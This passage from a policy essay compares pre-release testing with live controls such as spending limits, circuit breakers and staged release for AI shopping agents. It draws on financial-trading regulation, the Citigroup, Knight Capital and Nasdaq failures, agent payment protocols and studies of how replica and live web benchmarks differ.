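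Heath Tarbert, then the CFTC's chairman, argued that Regulation AT would have locked in a 2015 list of controls while computers and markets changed. He said exchanges understood their own risks better than the regulator did and already had good reason to manage them. The CFTC instead proposed and later adopted three general principles. Exchanges must apply risk controls to all electronic orders, report significant disruptions, and have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading. An exchange may include systems testing in its rules, but the principles do not require it to provide a test environment.

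Opponents of a duty can fairly point out that American exchanges built test environments before any rule required them to, if the CFTC was right about existing practice. But those exchanges earned much of their income from automated traders and so had good reason not to make testing difficult, whereas Amazon has no such reason to help Meta test its agents.

### Sandboxes and replicas that no law requires

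The companies that offer test tools for AI agents today mostly want agents to succeed. Stripe earns money from payments, while OpenAI and Google want merchants to accept purchases by agents. Amazon's sandboxes serve sellers' software and business buyers, both of which bring it trade. These tools mainly cover connections, checkouts and payments, but help much less with misleading offers, slow sellers and marketplaces that refuse refunds.

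Developers can fill part of that gap with replicas, such as *ShopGym*'s cheap copies of online shops, or with simulated markets like *Magentic Marketplace* and *BazaarBench*. *ShopGym* works from an anonymised description of each shop, which should also reduce the risk of complaints about copied text or logos.

A replica has advantages over a platform's own sandbox. Its owner can link it to replicas of other platforms, break it in whatever ways seem useful and run thousands of tests without a platform's limits on traffic. The developer also doesn't have to show an unfinished product to the platform. That matters when the platform is a competitor, as Amazon would be if Meta wanted to test a new version of Muse. American trading firms fought hard to keep their source code from a regulator, and they would surely object at least as much to showing a rival how their software behaves.

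But replicas leave out what only the platform knows, such as its fraud checks and its rules for refusing refunds. In the worst case, the developer trains bad behavior out of the agent in the replica and then releases it into a marketplace that works differently.

Trading firms want exchanges to provide test environments even though they have some of the best private simulators. FIA EPTA, which represents these firms, insisted that firms should choose their own tests, but it also gave ESMA a long list of improvements it wanted in exchanges' environments. It asked for real trading symbols, realistic market data and the same price collars as in production. It wanted the environments to be free and open during business hours every working day, with a warning whenever the exchange changed the set-up. It explained that every difference from production forces firms to write extra code for the test,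 which makes the test less reliable.

Developers can partly work around not knowing a platform's exact rules by testing agents under a range of possible ones. They can build one replica that refunds everyone, another that refuses most requests and a third that takes two weeks to reply, and see whether the agent behaves sensibly in all of them. An agent that passes will probably cope with a real refund policy somewhere in that range. This works only for problems that the developer has thought of. Suppose a marketplace holds suspicious orders for human review without telling the buyer. If the developer hasn't considered that an order might be neither accepted nor refused, none of the replicas will include the delay that makes the agent buy a second printer.

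## The case for controlling agents on the live platform

The best argument for putting effort into the live platform is that no test environment contains everything that can go wrong on a real marketplace, but a spending limit blocks an overspend whatever the cause. A $300 limit would block the order for the second printer even if nobody had foreseen the delay that led the agent to place it. The limit would work whether the agent lost track of an order or fell for a dishonest seller's trick.

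People who hold this position can still think testing is useful. They only need to believe that an extra hour of engineering does more good on the live platform than in a test environment.

### What each control catches

Some controls check an action before it takes effect. A price limit would block the purchase of a $3,000 printer that the agent had mistaken for a $300 one, and a quantity limit would block an order for 100 printers. Trading firms call such checks pre-trade controls. The FCA found adequate ones at all the firms in its 2025 review. Many firms ran them on their own servers, so an order that broke a limit never reached the market.

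Limits on single orders don't stop an agent from placing one acceptable order after another, but a spending cap can, because it counts the total. A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given time. It catches an agent stuck in a loop, such as one that retries a failed payment every second, but not one that makes one bad purchase a week.

Circuit breakers apply to a whole market or product. An exchange pauses trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly, whoever is responsible. In the second and third weeks of March 2020, as the pandemic hit share prices, circuit breakers in Europe went off about 2,400 and 4,000 times, according to ESMA, compared with a long-term average of around 150 a week. National regulators and exchanges both reported that the breakers had worked well, though these counts can't show how far prices would have fallen without the pauses.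 A marketplace could similarly pause sales of a printer when orders for it jump to 50 times the usual number.

A kill switch stops an agent and cancels whatever it hasn't finished, but only as quickly as a person or program decides to use it. Reversible transactions help afterwards. If an agent buys an unwanted printer, a refund can undo most of the damage. There is no similar remedy once an agent has emailed a confidential file to a stranger.

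### Starting small, with real money

Staged release limits the damage from faults that nobody has found yet. Firms in the FCA's review moved algorithms into live markets slowly and in phases, starting with small pilot trades that they checked closely to confirm the algorithm behaved as expected. Many of the firms reviewed an established algorithm as thoroughly as a new one when they took it to a new market. The printer agent could begin with $20 orders of paper that a person approves, then move up to printers, and start again with paper on each new marketplace.

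The FCA noted that many firms had strong controls before and after each trade, but said firms still had to test their algorithms properly before deployment.

EU rules make a firm test its algorithms in an environment separate from its live systems. In response to an ESMA consultation, some trading firms asked for a looser separation, for example by letting firms trade dummy instruments on the live exchange. The algorithm would run against the exchange's real software and traffic without trading real shares. A marketplace could do the same by listing a fake printer that only test accounts can order.

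ESMA refused, saying that it continued to see risks in "experimenting with new algorithmic strategies or systems". It didn't specify the risks, but a faulty algorithm could flood the live exchange with messages about a dummy share, or send an order for a real one by mistake. Forbidding fake trades on a live exchange is consistent with allowing firms to make small real ones, because a pilot trade should come after the algorithm has passed its tests elsewhere.

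### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars, and so created orders worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a breakdown of what happened to them, in rounded figures:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
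|---|---|---|
| The trader created them by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Limits that no trader could override cancelled them | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163bn |
| They remained free to trade until the trader cancelled everything | 42 | $24.6bn |

The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares, or 0.3% of the basket, in about 14 minutes. The controls were only part of the reason it sold so little of the basket. The algorithm was also spreading the sales over the whole day, and a bank holiday had closed some of the markets. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

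The order got that far only after several failures. The trader checked a field that should have shown the basket's value, but a data feed was down. The software therefore used a price of -1 and displayed -58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden. A final box gave the total of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

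The firm lacked the most important limit, a fixed one on the whole basket, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. It did have a fixed limit of $2 billion on each stock, but for 349 stocks that would have allowed a basket of almost $700 billion. The FCA concluded that a fixed limit on the whole basket would have cancelled every order.

Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 15%. The firm had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020 because markets were volatile, and nobody had reviewed it in the two years since. This control suspended only eight orders, while limits on the rate of messages led to at least 226 suspensions.

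Human monitoring did worst. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, reports that a second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders.

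The case supports live controls, because hardly anyone would have thought to test what happens when someone enters a number in the wrong box while the data feed is down. A crude limit on the total would have been enough to stop the error, and the firm added one within 11 days. But the PRA also criticised the firm for testing each system separately and never following trades through all of them, which it said could have revealed gaps in the controls. The two regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total.

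### Spending limits for AI agents

Payment companies and AI developers are building similar limits for agents. OpenAI launched a payment service for its agents in November 2026, initially for subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never sees the user's card details, every purchase requires a security check, and the card's usual protections still apply to eligible disputes. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan.

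This approach applies staged release to an agent's authority as well as to its number of users. OpenAI expects people to eventually let agents buy without asking, within set spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Visa also expects most agent purchases to need the consumer's approval at first.

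Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) describes how an agent could make purchases without a person present. The user signs limits in advance, and the agent then signs the final purchase. The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* can include a price range, a total budget, permitted sellers and a range of dates. The office could let its agent spend up to $300 at either of two marketplaces before Friday.

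Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the company that holds the payment details must check these limits before it releases anything the agent can pay with. The seller separately checks that the agent may buy those items. The checks must run in ordinary, predictable code, even at a company that otherwise uses a language model to deal with agents. If a seller's persuasive message fooled the printer agent, the code would still reject a $310 payment.

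The choice of limit matters here as much as it did at Citigroup. If the office sets only a price range, two $280 printers would both fall within it. A $300 budget would stop the second purchase, because whoever checks the budget must add each approved payment to a running total, even if the agent never receives confirmation of the first payment. The protocol also forbids an agent to present another authorisation until it has received a rejection of the previous one. But a badly built agent might ignore that rule, so the office is safer with the budget.

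Stripe has a different tool, still in private preview. *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a payment token that works for one seller, up to a maximum amount, until it expires or the agent revokes it. However, the agent sets the maximum to match the purchase total. The maximum protects the office from a seller charging more than the agreed price, but if the agent picks a $900 printer, it will presumably create a $900 token.

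Google and Mastercard have handed their work on agent payments to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, argues that without a common standard, each company would express limits and consent in its own way. The office's budget could then work on one marketplace and have no effect on the next.

### Mistakes within the limits

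An agent can keep to every limit and still do the wrong thing. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The family authorised the spending and the sellers delivered what the agent ordered, so the bookings would not have triggered any control on price or quantity. A law could reassign the loss, but Wagman points out that no rule currently determines who should bear it.

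If the family had to approve each purchase, they would catch the wrong weekend as long as they read the details. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear and thinks it should, since an agent that always has to ask is only "a faster checkout button". One clear total on a phone is much easier to read than 711 warnings, but the safeguard may still weaken over time because people who have approved 50 correct purchases will probably check the next one less carefully.

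Even when a user gives an agent a plain instruction, other companies involved in the purchase may not see it. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by Aashis Luitel, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop sees a valid permission to use the account, which the user may have granted weeks earlier, but only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. Banks may also see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

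Luitel suggests turning each request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchases. This should work for "do not buy", but it is much harder for "a nice hotel near the beach".

The most serious objection to relying on live controls is that the first failure harms a real person. A trading firm that sends a pilot trade risks its own money and knows that it is running a trial. The first customers of a shopping agent may not know they are part of a trial, and the sellers they deal with won't know either. A developer can test the agent on its own staff first, but eventually it has to try the agent on outsiders.

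Small trials are also bad at finding rare faults. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 purchases. The chance of seeing at least one in 50 pilot purchases is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 purchases. Running that many in a test environment would cost far less and hurt no one, though it would reveal the fault only if the environment included whatever causes it.

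Limits set for each agent can also miss a fault that many agents share. Suppose 100,000 people use the same shopping agent, each with a $300 limit, and a bad update makes every copy buy the wrong thing. The agents could spend $30 million without any of them exceeding its limit. Citigroup's limit on each stock had the same problem.

Someone has to watch the total to catch this. A circuit breaker would trip if all the agents bought the same printer, but probably not if they bought 100,000 different products. The developer can count purchases across every marketplace, while a marketplace sees only its own. Luitel notes that a shop may recognise an agent's provider without being able to identify the particular agent. A marketplace could then pause all of that provider's agents at once, but this would also block customers whose agents were working properly.

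## How well exchange tests have predicted live trading

Trading firms tested software in exchanges' test environments long before AI shopping agents existed, so finance has the longest record of whether such tests work. The ideal study would compare many algorithms' test results with their performance in live trading and count how often the tests predicted what went wrong. The closest substitutes are ESMA's 2021 review, which rests on consultation answers, and the FCA's 2025 review, which relied heavily on firms' own documents. Trading firms probably have the data for this comparison, because they monitor their pilot trades closely, but they have little to gain from publishing the faults their tests missed.

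Researchers have also measured how simulated markets respond to orders, and regulators have published detailed accounts of failures. These accounts make testing look worse than it is because regulators don't write enforcement orders about faults that tests caught.

### What firms said about realism

Most respondents told ESMA that exchanges' test environments were fit for purpose, but most also wanted at least some improvements. Respondents considered the environments appropriate for checking an algorithm's basic logic, which is what a conformance test needs. Some said the environments were suitable only for testing connections, simple algorithms and some kinds of stress. These respondents thought exchanges would have to make them better and more reliable before anyone could test complex systems or how algorithms behave in disorderly markets.

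ESMA gives no counts, so it's impossible to say how many firms had serious complaints. It says that a large group commented on how poorly the environments represented real trading and suggested adding what was missing.

Like FIA EPTA, they wanted real instruments and better data. Stale or implausible prices may make an algorithm behave in ways it never would in production, or may hide a fault that real prices would expose. They also wanted enough liquidity, meaning enough orders to trade against. If nobody in the test environment will sell, an algorithm can't buy, so the firm can't see how the algorithm behaves after a purchase.

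Respondents also asked for test environments to have the same message capacity as the live exchange. An algorithm may work well at 100 messages a second but fail at 10,000, when confirmations arrive late and it has to decide whether an order went through. They also suggested setting dates for simulating stressed markets and holding open testing sessions.

According to ESMA, only one respondent complained that exchanges should let algorithms interact with other algorithms in tests. TraderServe argued the same. The lack of such interaction may be the most important gap in testing for disorderly markets. A price spiral requires several traders responding to one another's orders, so a firm can't observe one by testing its algorithm alone.

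Everyone who answered had a reason to call existing arrangements good enough. Exchanges would have to pay for better environments, and firms feared prescriptive new tests, though firms also stood to gain from better environments. The specific complaints are probably more informative than the overall verdict, because a firm has to have used an environment to know that its data are poor.

ESMA concluded that the testing rules "are perceived to have delivered on their objectives". It said it would consider the suggestions for more realistic environments when it next reviewed the detailed rules.

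### The argument from March 2020

Respondents' main evidence that testing worked was the start of the pandemic. Share prices swung sharply in March 2020, and many respondents pointed out that algorithmic trading firms had caused no major problems. Some added that exchanges had generally stayed resilient, and concluded that tougher test scenarios were unnecessary.

This is evidence that weak test environments have not left markets full of algorithms that malfunction as soon as markets come under stress, since March 2020 would have been a likely time for such failures to appear.

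The calm month is much weaker evidence that the tests were responsible. Exchanges' circuit breakers paused trading thousands of times a week that month. If an algorithm had started to drive down a share price, a circuit breaker might well have stopped it before anyone traced the fall to that algorithm. FESE, the exchanges' federation, told ESMA that circuit breakers, limits on the ratio of orders to trades, and testing requirements had all "proved their efficiency". Since they were all operating at once, we can't tell from a calm month how much each contributed.

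Many of the algorithms trading in March 2020 had presumably been running for some time, and their owners had been able to correct faults that appeared only in live trading. Their good behaviour that month therefore partly reflects those corrections, which a new algorithm that has passed the same tests has not had.

March 2020 also tested systems only against fast price moves and high volumes, and many software faults have nothing to do with either. Citigroup's mistaken basket in 2022 began with a number entered in the wrong field, and Knight Capital's losses in 2012 began with a file missing from a server.

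EU rules base firms' stress tests on the previous six months of trading, but a few respondents wanted to choose realistic scenarios themselves, citing the pandemic as an example. A firm that ran its stress test in February 2020 would have used the months before the crash. The tests that firms credited with keeping March calm may therefore not have included conditions like those in the crash.

### What happens to an order in a replay

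Firms that want more market activity than a test environment offers can replay old data. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) described replay as by far the most common way to simulate a market when testing a trading strategy. Following a single order is the easiest way to see replay's weakness.

An exchange keeps an order book, which lists the prices at which people are currently willing to buy and sell. Suppose the cheapest offers to sell a share are 2,000 shares at $10.00, 3,000 at $10.01 and 5,000 at $10.02. An algorithm that buys 10,000 shares at once takes all of them:

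2,000 × 10.00 + 3,000 × 10.01 + 5,000 × 10.02 = $100,130

The average price is $10.013 a share. A very simple replay would let the algorithm buy everything at the last traded price. If that price was $10.00, the replay would understate the cost by $130. A better replay fills the order from the recorded offers and calculates the cost correctly for this order.

The recording becomes unrealistic at the next order, because it comes from a day when nobody bought those 10,000 shares. The next recorded order book still shows all the offers, so if the algorithm buys another 10,000 shares, it pays $10.013 again. In a live market, the cheap offers would be gone until someone replaced them, and sellers who had noticed a large buyer might ask for more. Suppose they offer the same quantities again at prices two cents higher.

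| How the market responds | Average price, first order | Average price, second order | Total cost above $10.00 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replay at the last price | $10.000 | $10.000 | $0 |
| Replay of the recorded order book | $10.013 | $10.013 | $260 |
| Live market, sellers return two cents higher | $10.013 | $10.033 | $460 |

The two-cent figure is hypothetical, and in a busy market the offers might return at the old prices within seconds. But the algorithm's owner can't learn from a replay whether they would.

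Some replays do better by feeding the recorded orders one at a time into a working copy of the exchange's matching software, so that shares the algorithm has bought are no longer for sale. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) distinguishes direct impact, when an order uses up the best offers, from indirect impact, when other traders respond to the changed order book. A careful replay can reproduce direct impact but not indirect impact, because the recorded traders can't respond to the algorithm's orders.

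*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) simulates betting markets by replaying recorded data, and acknowledges that no recorded participant changes a price or withdraws an order in response to the algorithms under test. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) also uses replay and acknowledges the same limitation.

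The omission matters less for small traders. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) tested an algorithm by replaying recorded trading in a single futures contract. The replay added the algorithm's trades to the day's volume, although in reality they would have displaced someone else's. The paper describes this assumption as mild when the algorithm accounted for 4.5% of trading and strained at 6.9%, though the algorithm's share was far higher than that at some moments. These are the paper's own judgements about one very actively traded product, but they give a rough idea of how large a trader's share can get before replay becomes doubtful.

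A replay of last month's offers would therefore be an adequate test for one agent shopping for the cheapest printer, but not for 100,000 copies of it that all prefer the same printer.

Replay tends to overstate an algorithm's profits. Balch and colleagues warn that a strategy refined in replay may exploit patterns that would disappear if the market responded to it. A worse problem for a regulator is that replay can't show whether an algorithm amplifies price movements, which ESMA wanted tests to do. In a live market, an algorithm that sells whenever the price falls could push the price down further and cause itself to sell again. In a replay, the price follows the recording however much the algorithm sells, so even a dangerous algorithm would pass.

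### Simulators that respond

The alternative is to fill the market with simulated traders. Balch and colleagues used a program called ABIDES that can run the same trading algorithm in a replay or in an interactive simulation. For the replay, one program acted as the exchange and another resubmitted an hour of recorded orders, totaling 86,615 messages. The algorithm being tested placed orders between half and ten times the size of the best available offer or bid. For the interactive version, they replaced the recording with hundreds of simple traders that each had a rough estimate of what the share was worth. These traders look at the current price before placing an order, so a large purchase can change what they do next. Balch and colleagues recognized that the main weakness of this approach was that nobody knew whether a market made up of such traders was realistic.

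Researchers usually check a simulator's realism by running it and seeing whether it produces roughly the right volumes, price changes and gaps between buying and selling prices. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, did this for four American shares that traded at around $30. Their simulator describes the market by the gap between the best buying and selling prices and the balance between the quantities on each side. They counted how often each event had followed each combination of the two in two years of data, and the simulator draws its next event at random according to those frequencies.

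In 1,000 hours of simulated trading in Pfizer shares, the mix of events and the average volatility resembled the real data. But extreme price moves were too rare, because the basic model can't produce those caused by outside shocks or by persistent buying or selling. A regulator worried about disorderly markets would most want a simulation to reproduce these extreme moves.

The basic model also responded unrealistically to a large order. The price rose while the simulated trader was buying, but it did not fall back afterwards, as real prices tend to. Noble and colleagues added a rule that makes sales more likely after a burst of buying. They set its strength to match a pattern that economic theory predicts, so the simulator's response is only as accurate as the theory.

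Modelling the trader's own effect on the market changed which trading strategies looked attractive. Without it, one strategy's profits kept rising as it was allowed to hold a larger position, but with it, profits levelled off or fell beyond a certain size. The paper concludes that a simulator that ignores this effect "overstates profits and understates risk". A firm that relied on such a simulator might choose the settings that would do worst in live trading.

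Noble and colleagues also found that about a quarter of events followed the previous one too quickly for anyone to have seen it and responded, because an order and the resulting update take about 29 microseconds to travel to the exchange and back. Some of these events are coincidences, while others come from rivals racing to act on the same information. A test environment that fills every order will therefore overestimate how often a fast algorithm gets its trade. They could model these races only crudely, because public data leave out orders that arrived too late. They say a proper model would need the exchange's private data, which supports the firms that told ESMA that exchanges are best placed to simulate their own markets.

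A more direct way to judge a simulator is to place a large order in it and measure the response. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five simulators that, somewhat like language models, had learned to predict the next message in a stream of real orders. None had been taught how prices should respond to a large purchase.

To judge the response, they used a regularity that economists have found in many markets, the square-root law:

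price change = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Here σ is the share's daily volatility, Q is the order's size, V is the day's trading volume, and Y is a constant of about 0.5. If volatility is 2% and someone buys 1% of the day's volume, the price should rise by about 0.5 × 2% × 0.1, or 0.1%. Buying four times as much should only double the rise, to 0.2%, because new sellers arrive while the buyer is still trading.

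The team placed 100 small buy orders, one after another, in each simulator's market and repeated the test with sell orders to cancel out any unrelated price drift. They also ran a version in which the orders were filled but hidden from the simulator. The effect on the price was at least three times larger when the orders were visible to the simulator, which shows that it was responding to them and not just running out of offers.

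The simulated prices responded far too strongly to orders. For the chipmaker AMD, the 100 orders totaled only about 2,000 shares, yet they moved the simulated price by between 0.17% and 0.70%, four to 17 times as much as a real purchase of that size would. Price impact also grew too quickly with order size. Buying four times as much moved the price about 2.5 to 3.6 times as far, while the square-root law predicts twice as far.

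After a real purchase of this kind, the price typically falls by about a third of the rise fairly soon and about half eventually. In four of the five simulators, the price was still above its peak at the end of the test. It fell in the fifth, but that simulator's price drifted downwards even without an extra order. All five simulators failed in broadly the same way on all five shares tested. The errors were largest for the one company whose data was not used to train the simulators.

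Nigmatulin and colleagues suspect that the simulators' memory is too short. The simulators use only the most recent 500 or 4,000 messages, while the AMD test lasts about 40,000, so by the end they have no record of the price before the buying began. The simulators that use 4,000 messages did no better than those that use 500, but 4,000 is still only about a tenth of the test.

The same study included an ordinary replay, which resembled real trading more closely than any of the five simulators but did not respond to the inserted orders. Among simulators that do respond, those with more realistic statistics tended to respond more realistically for Google's shares but less realistically for Microsoft's. A regulator who approved test environments by checking their statistics could therefore approve one that, like the replay, doesn't respond to orders.

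Because these simulators exaggerate the market's response to orders, they might fail a harmless algorithm by showing it moving a price that real traders would have kept steady. Firms could also learn from them to trade too cautiously. A replay, which leaves out the market's response, could instead pass a dangerous algorithm. Even this benchmark compares simulators with averages from earlier studies of real markets, not with the results of placing the same orders live.

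### Knight Capital

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, has described two failures from 2012 in enough detail for readers to consider whether a better exchange test environment would have prevented them. In one, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trading on 1 August. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

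Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares bought so far and stopped once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the program. In 2005 Knight's engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked without it.

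In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician mistakenly left the new code off one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

When the exchange's programme began, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which had no counter and, like the printer agent that ordered twice, kept sending orders for purchases and sales that were already complete. Just 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 different shares.

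A more realistic exchange environment would probably not have helped Knight. The new code worked, so it would have passed a test in any simulated market. The fault was that the eighth server did not have the code Knight thought it had installed. If Knight had built a test copy of its system, its engineers would most likely have put the new code on all eight machines, and the copy would have worked.

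Knight could have connected the eighth server to a test environment and sent it an order with the switch on. Even a crude environment would have exposed the problem, as long as it filled orders, because Power Peg would have kept buying. But anyone careful enough to test each server separately would probably have noticed the missing code without the test. A second technician checking the installation, as the SEC suggested, could have averted the whole event with much less work.

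The SEC also said that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter. This supports testing, but Knight could have run the test on its own computers. Even if a rule like Europe's had required a test after a substantial change, Knight might not have tested Power Peg, which it had stopped using two years earlier.

Installing the code in stages didn't help either. Knight put it on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the exchange's programme didn't start until 1 August, so until then Knight couldn't watch the new code handle the orders it was written for.

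Better live controls could have limited the damage. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it, a check that would have caught the fault even if nobody knew about Power Peg.

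Knight's staff then made the problem worse while trying to fix it during live trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those as well. An emergency rehearsal might have prevented this, and a test environment would have been a good place to hold one.

Some other traders also got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. In 37 of the stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight made up over half the trading.

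### Facebook's first day on Nasdaq

The other failure was in an exchange's own software. When Facebook's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 18 May 2012, the exchange had to collect the waiting orders and find one opening price at which to match buyers with sellers, a process Nasdaq calls the cross.

Before completing the cross, the software checked whether anyone had cancelled an order during the calculation. If so, it calculated again, and new cancellations during each recalculation could force another. Courthouse News quotes the SEC as saying this risk was greatest when many orders and cancellations arrived in rapid succession.

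Before Facebook's listing, Nasdaq had tested the cross with no more than 40,000 orders. The law-firm article *SEC Fines NASDAQ $10 Million Over Facebook IPO* reports that nearly 500,000 arrived on the day, about 12 times as many. It also reports that a calculation that normally took about one millisecond was taking 20 milliseconds, which left more time for another cancellation to arrive before the calculation finished.

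The cross got stuck in this loop and fell 19 minutes behind. Seward & Kissel's *SEC fines NASDAQ for violations surrounding Facebook IPO*, a summary by another law firm, explains that Nasdaq's officials switched to a backup without knowing about the delay. As a result, the cross wrongly left out 38,000 orders, and Nasdaq itself ended up selling more than 3 million Facebook shares it didn't own, worth about $129 million.

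A better test environment could well have caught this fault. Unlike Knight's missing file, the loop was part of the software that Nasdaq meant to run, so an accurate copy would have contained it. The copy would have needed enough capacity to receive hundreds of thousands of orders, one of the improvements firms later requested from ESMA. It would also have needed many cancellations, because half a million orders might have gone through without trouble if nobody had cancelled any.

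No single member could have produced that load by testing its own algorithm. Nasdaq would have had to invite many members to send and cancel orders at the same time, or generate the traffic itself. Since Nasdaq could have run this larger test on its own, the case supports requiring exchanges to test their own systems at least as strongly as it supports requiring them to provide test environments for members.

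Before the listing, Nasdaq had to guess how many orders would arrive, so the need to test with 500,000 is easier to see in hindsight, though a famous company's first day of trading was an obvious reason to guess high. The SEC put most of the blame on the software's design and on Nasdaq officials' decisions once the problem appeared. Seward & Kissel note that a real-time check of the system's status would have revealed the delay, but nobody ran one.

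A marketplace that admits AI agents could face a similar rush when a scarce product goes on sale and thousands of agents order, retry and cancel within seconds. To find a loop like Nasdaq's, developers would need to test their agents together at realistic volumes, because testing them one at a time would not reveal it.

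## How well tests of AI agents predict what they do in use

AI researchers have published some of the comparisons that are missing for trading software, running the same agents on imitation and live websites, and with simulated customers and real people. OpenAI has also compared its forecasts of new models' bad behaviour with what the models did after release. Many of these studies count completed tasks, which is only part of what matters for safety, because some failures do more harm than others. For example, an agent asked to buy a printer wastes a little time if it gives up, but wastes money if it buys two.

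### Replica websites and live ones

The closest comparison comes from *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of 153 replica websites that 57 volunteers built with help from coding agents. The team compared four agents' scores on WebVoyager, an older set of tasks on 15 live websites, with their scores on replicas of the same sites.

| Agent | Tasks completed on live sites | Tasks completed on replicas | Difference in points |
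|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 |

Every agent scored higher on the replicas than on the live sites, and the agents ranked in the same order on both. With only four agents, two unrelated rankings would match one time in 24, so the matching order is encouraging but not conclusive. The gaps between their scores, however, changed a lot. Qwen3-VL-235B beat GPT-5.1 by 10.5 points on the live sites but by only 1.7 on the replicas.

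If a regulator required agents to score 70% before release, three of the four agents would pass on the replicas but only one on the live sites. A replica can help a developer choose between two agents, but an agent that reaches the pass mark on a replica may score quite differently on the real site.

The WebHarbor team attributes the gap to changing content and access restrictions. Website changes had made 22% of WebVoyager's tasks outdated, and bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, another set of tasks on live sites. Blocking probably does not explain the whole gap, because the smallest model's live score matches a score that already excludes attempts stopped by checks such as CAPTCHAs.

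*Get In, Decide, Prove* points out that an agent's failure on a live site can reflect the agent's limits, the site's restrictions, or both. If Amazon blocks Muse, Muse's failure to buy a printer there shows nothing about how well it shops. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that controlled and live tests provide complementary evidence and that neither can replace the other. Muse's developer needs to know both whether it can shop and whether marketplaces will allow it to.

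Replicas also have faults. In a pilot study of 26 WebHarbor sites, 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match the product, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing. The coding agents often overlooked these defects, so people checked each site in two or three rounds of one to two hours. Interactive maps and live price displays remained approximations.

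Many imitation websites also lack the disruptions found on real ones. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to make generated sites more realistic. *WAREX* (2025) added realistic stress conditions to three widely used sets of tasks, and agents that had done well before did much worse.

### Live tests that mislead

A test such as WebVoyager can give the wrong impression even though it runs on live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, noted that developers were reporting success rates near 90% on it. They built a deliberately simple agent that typed a query into Google and opened one of the results. It completed 51% of a sample of the tasks without using the websites' own functions.

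The team then created Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and had people judge the results. Six well-known agents completed 28% to 61% of the tasks, and the simple search agent completed 22% of a sample. The earlier scores were high because many tasks were easy and the automatic grading was unreliable. Fake sites were not the cause, since both sets of tasks used real websites.

Agents have improved since then. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the highest score among 22 evaluations on Online-Mind2Web was 42.3%. A small model that the WebHarbor team trained in 2026 scored 70.4%, although that figure excludes blocked attempts and comes from a different judge. On 306 test tasks on WebHarbor's replicas, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 86.7% according to scripted checks and 95.4% according to an AI judge. The best agents now fail few tasks on these replicas, and the choice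 of grader changes the score by almost nine points.

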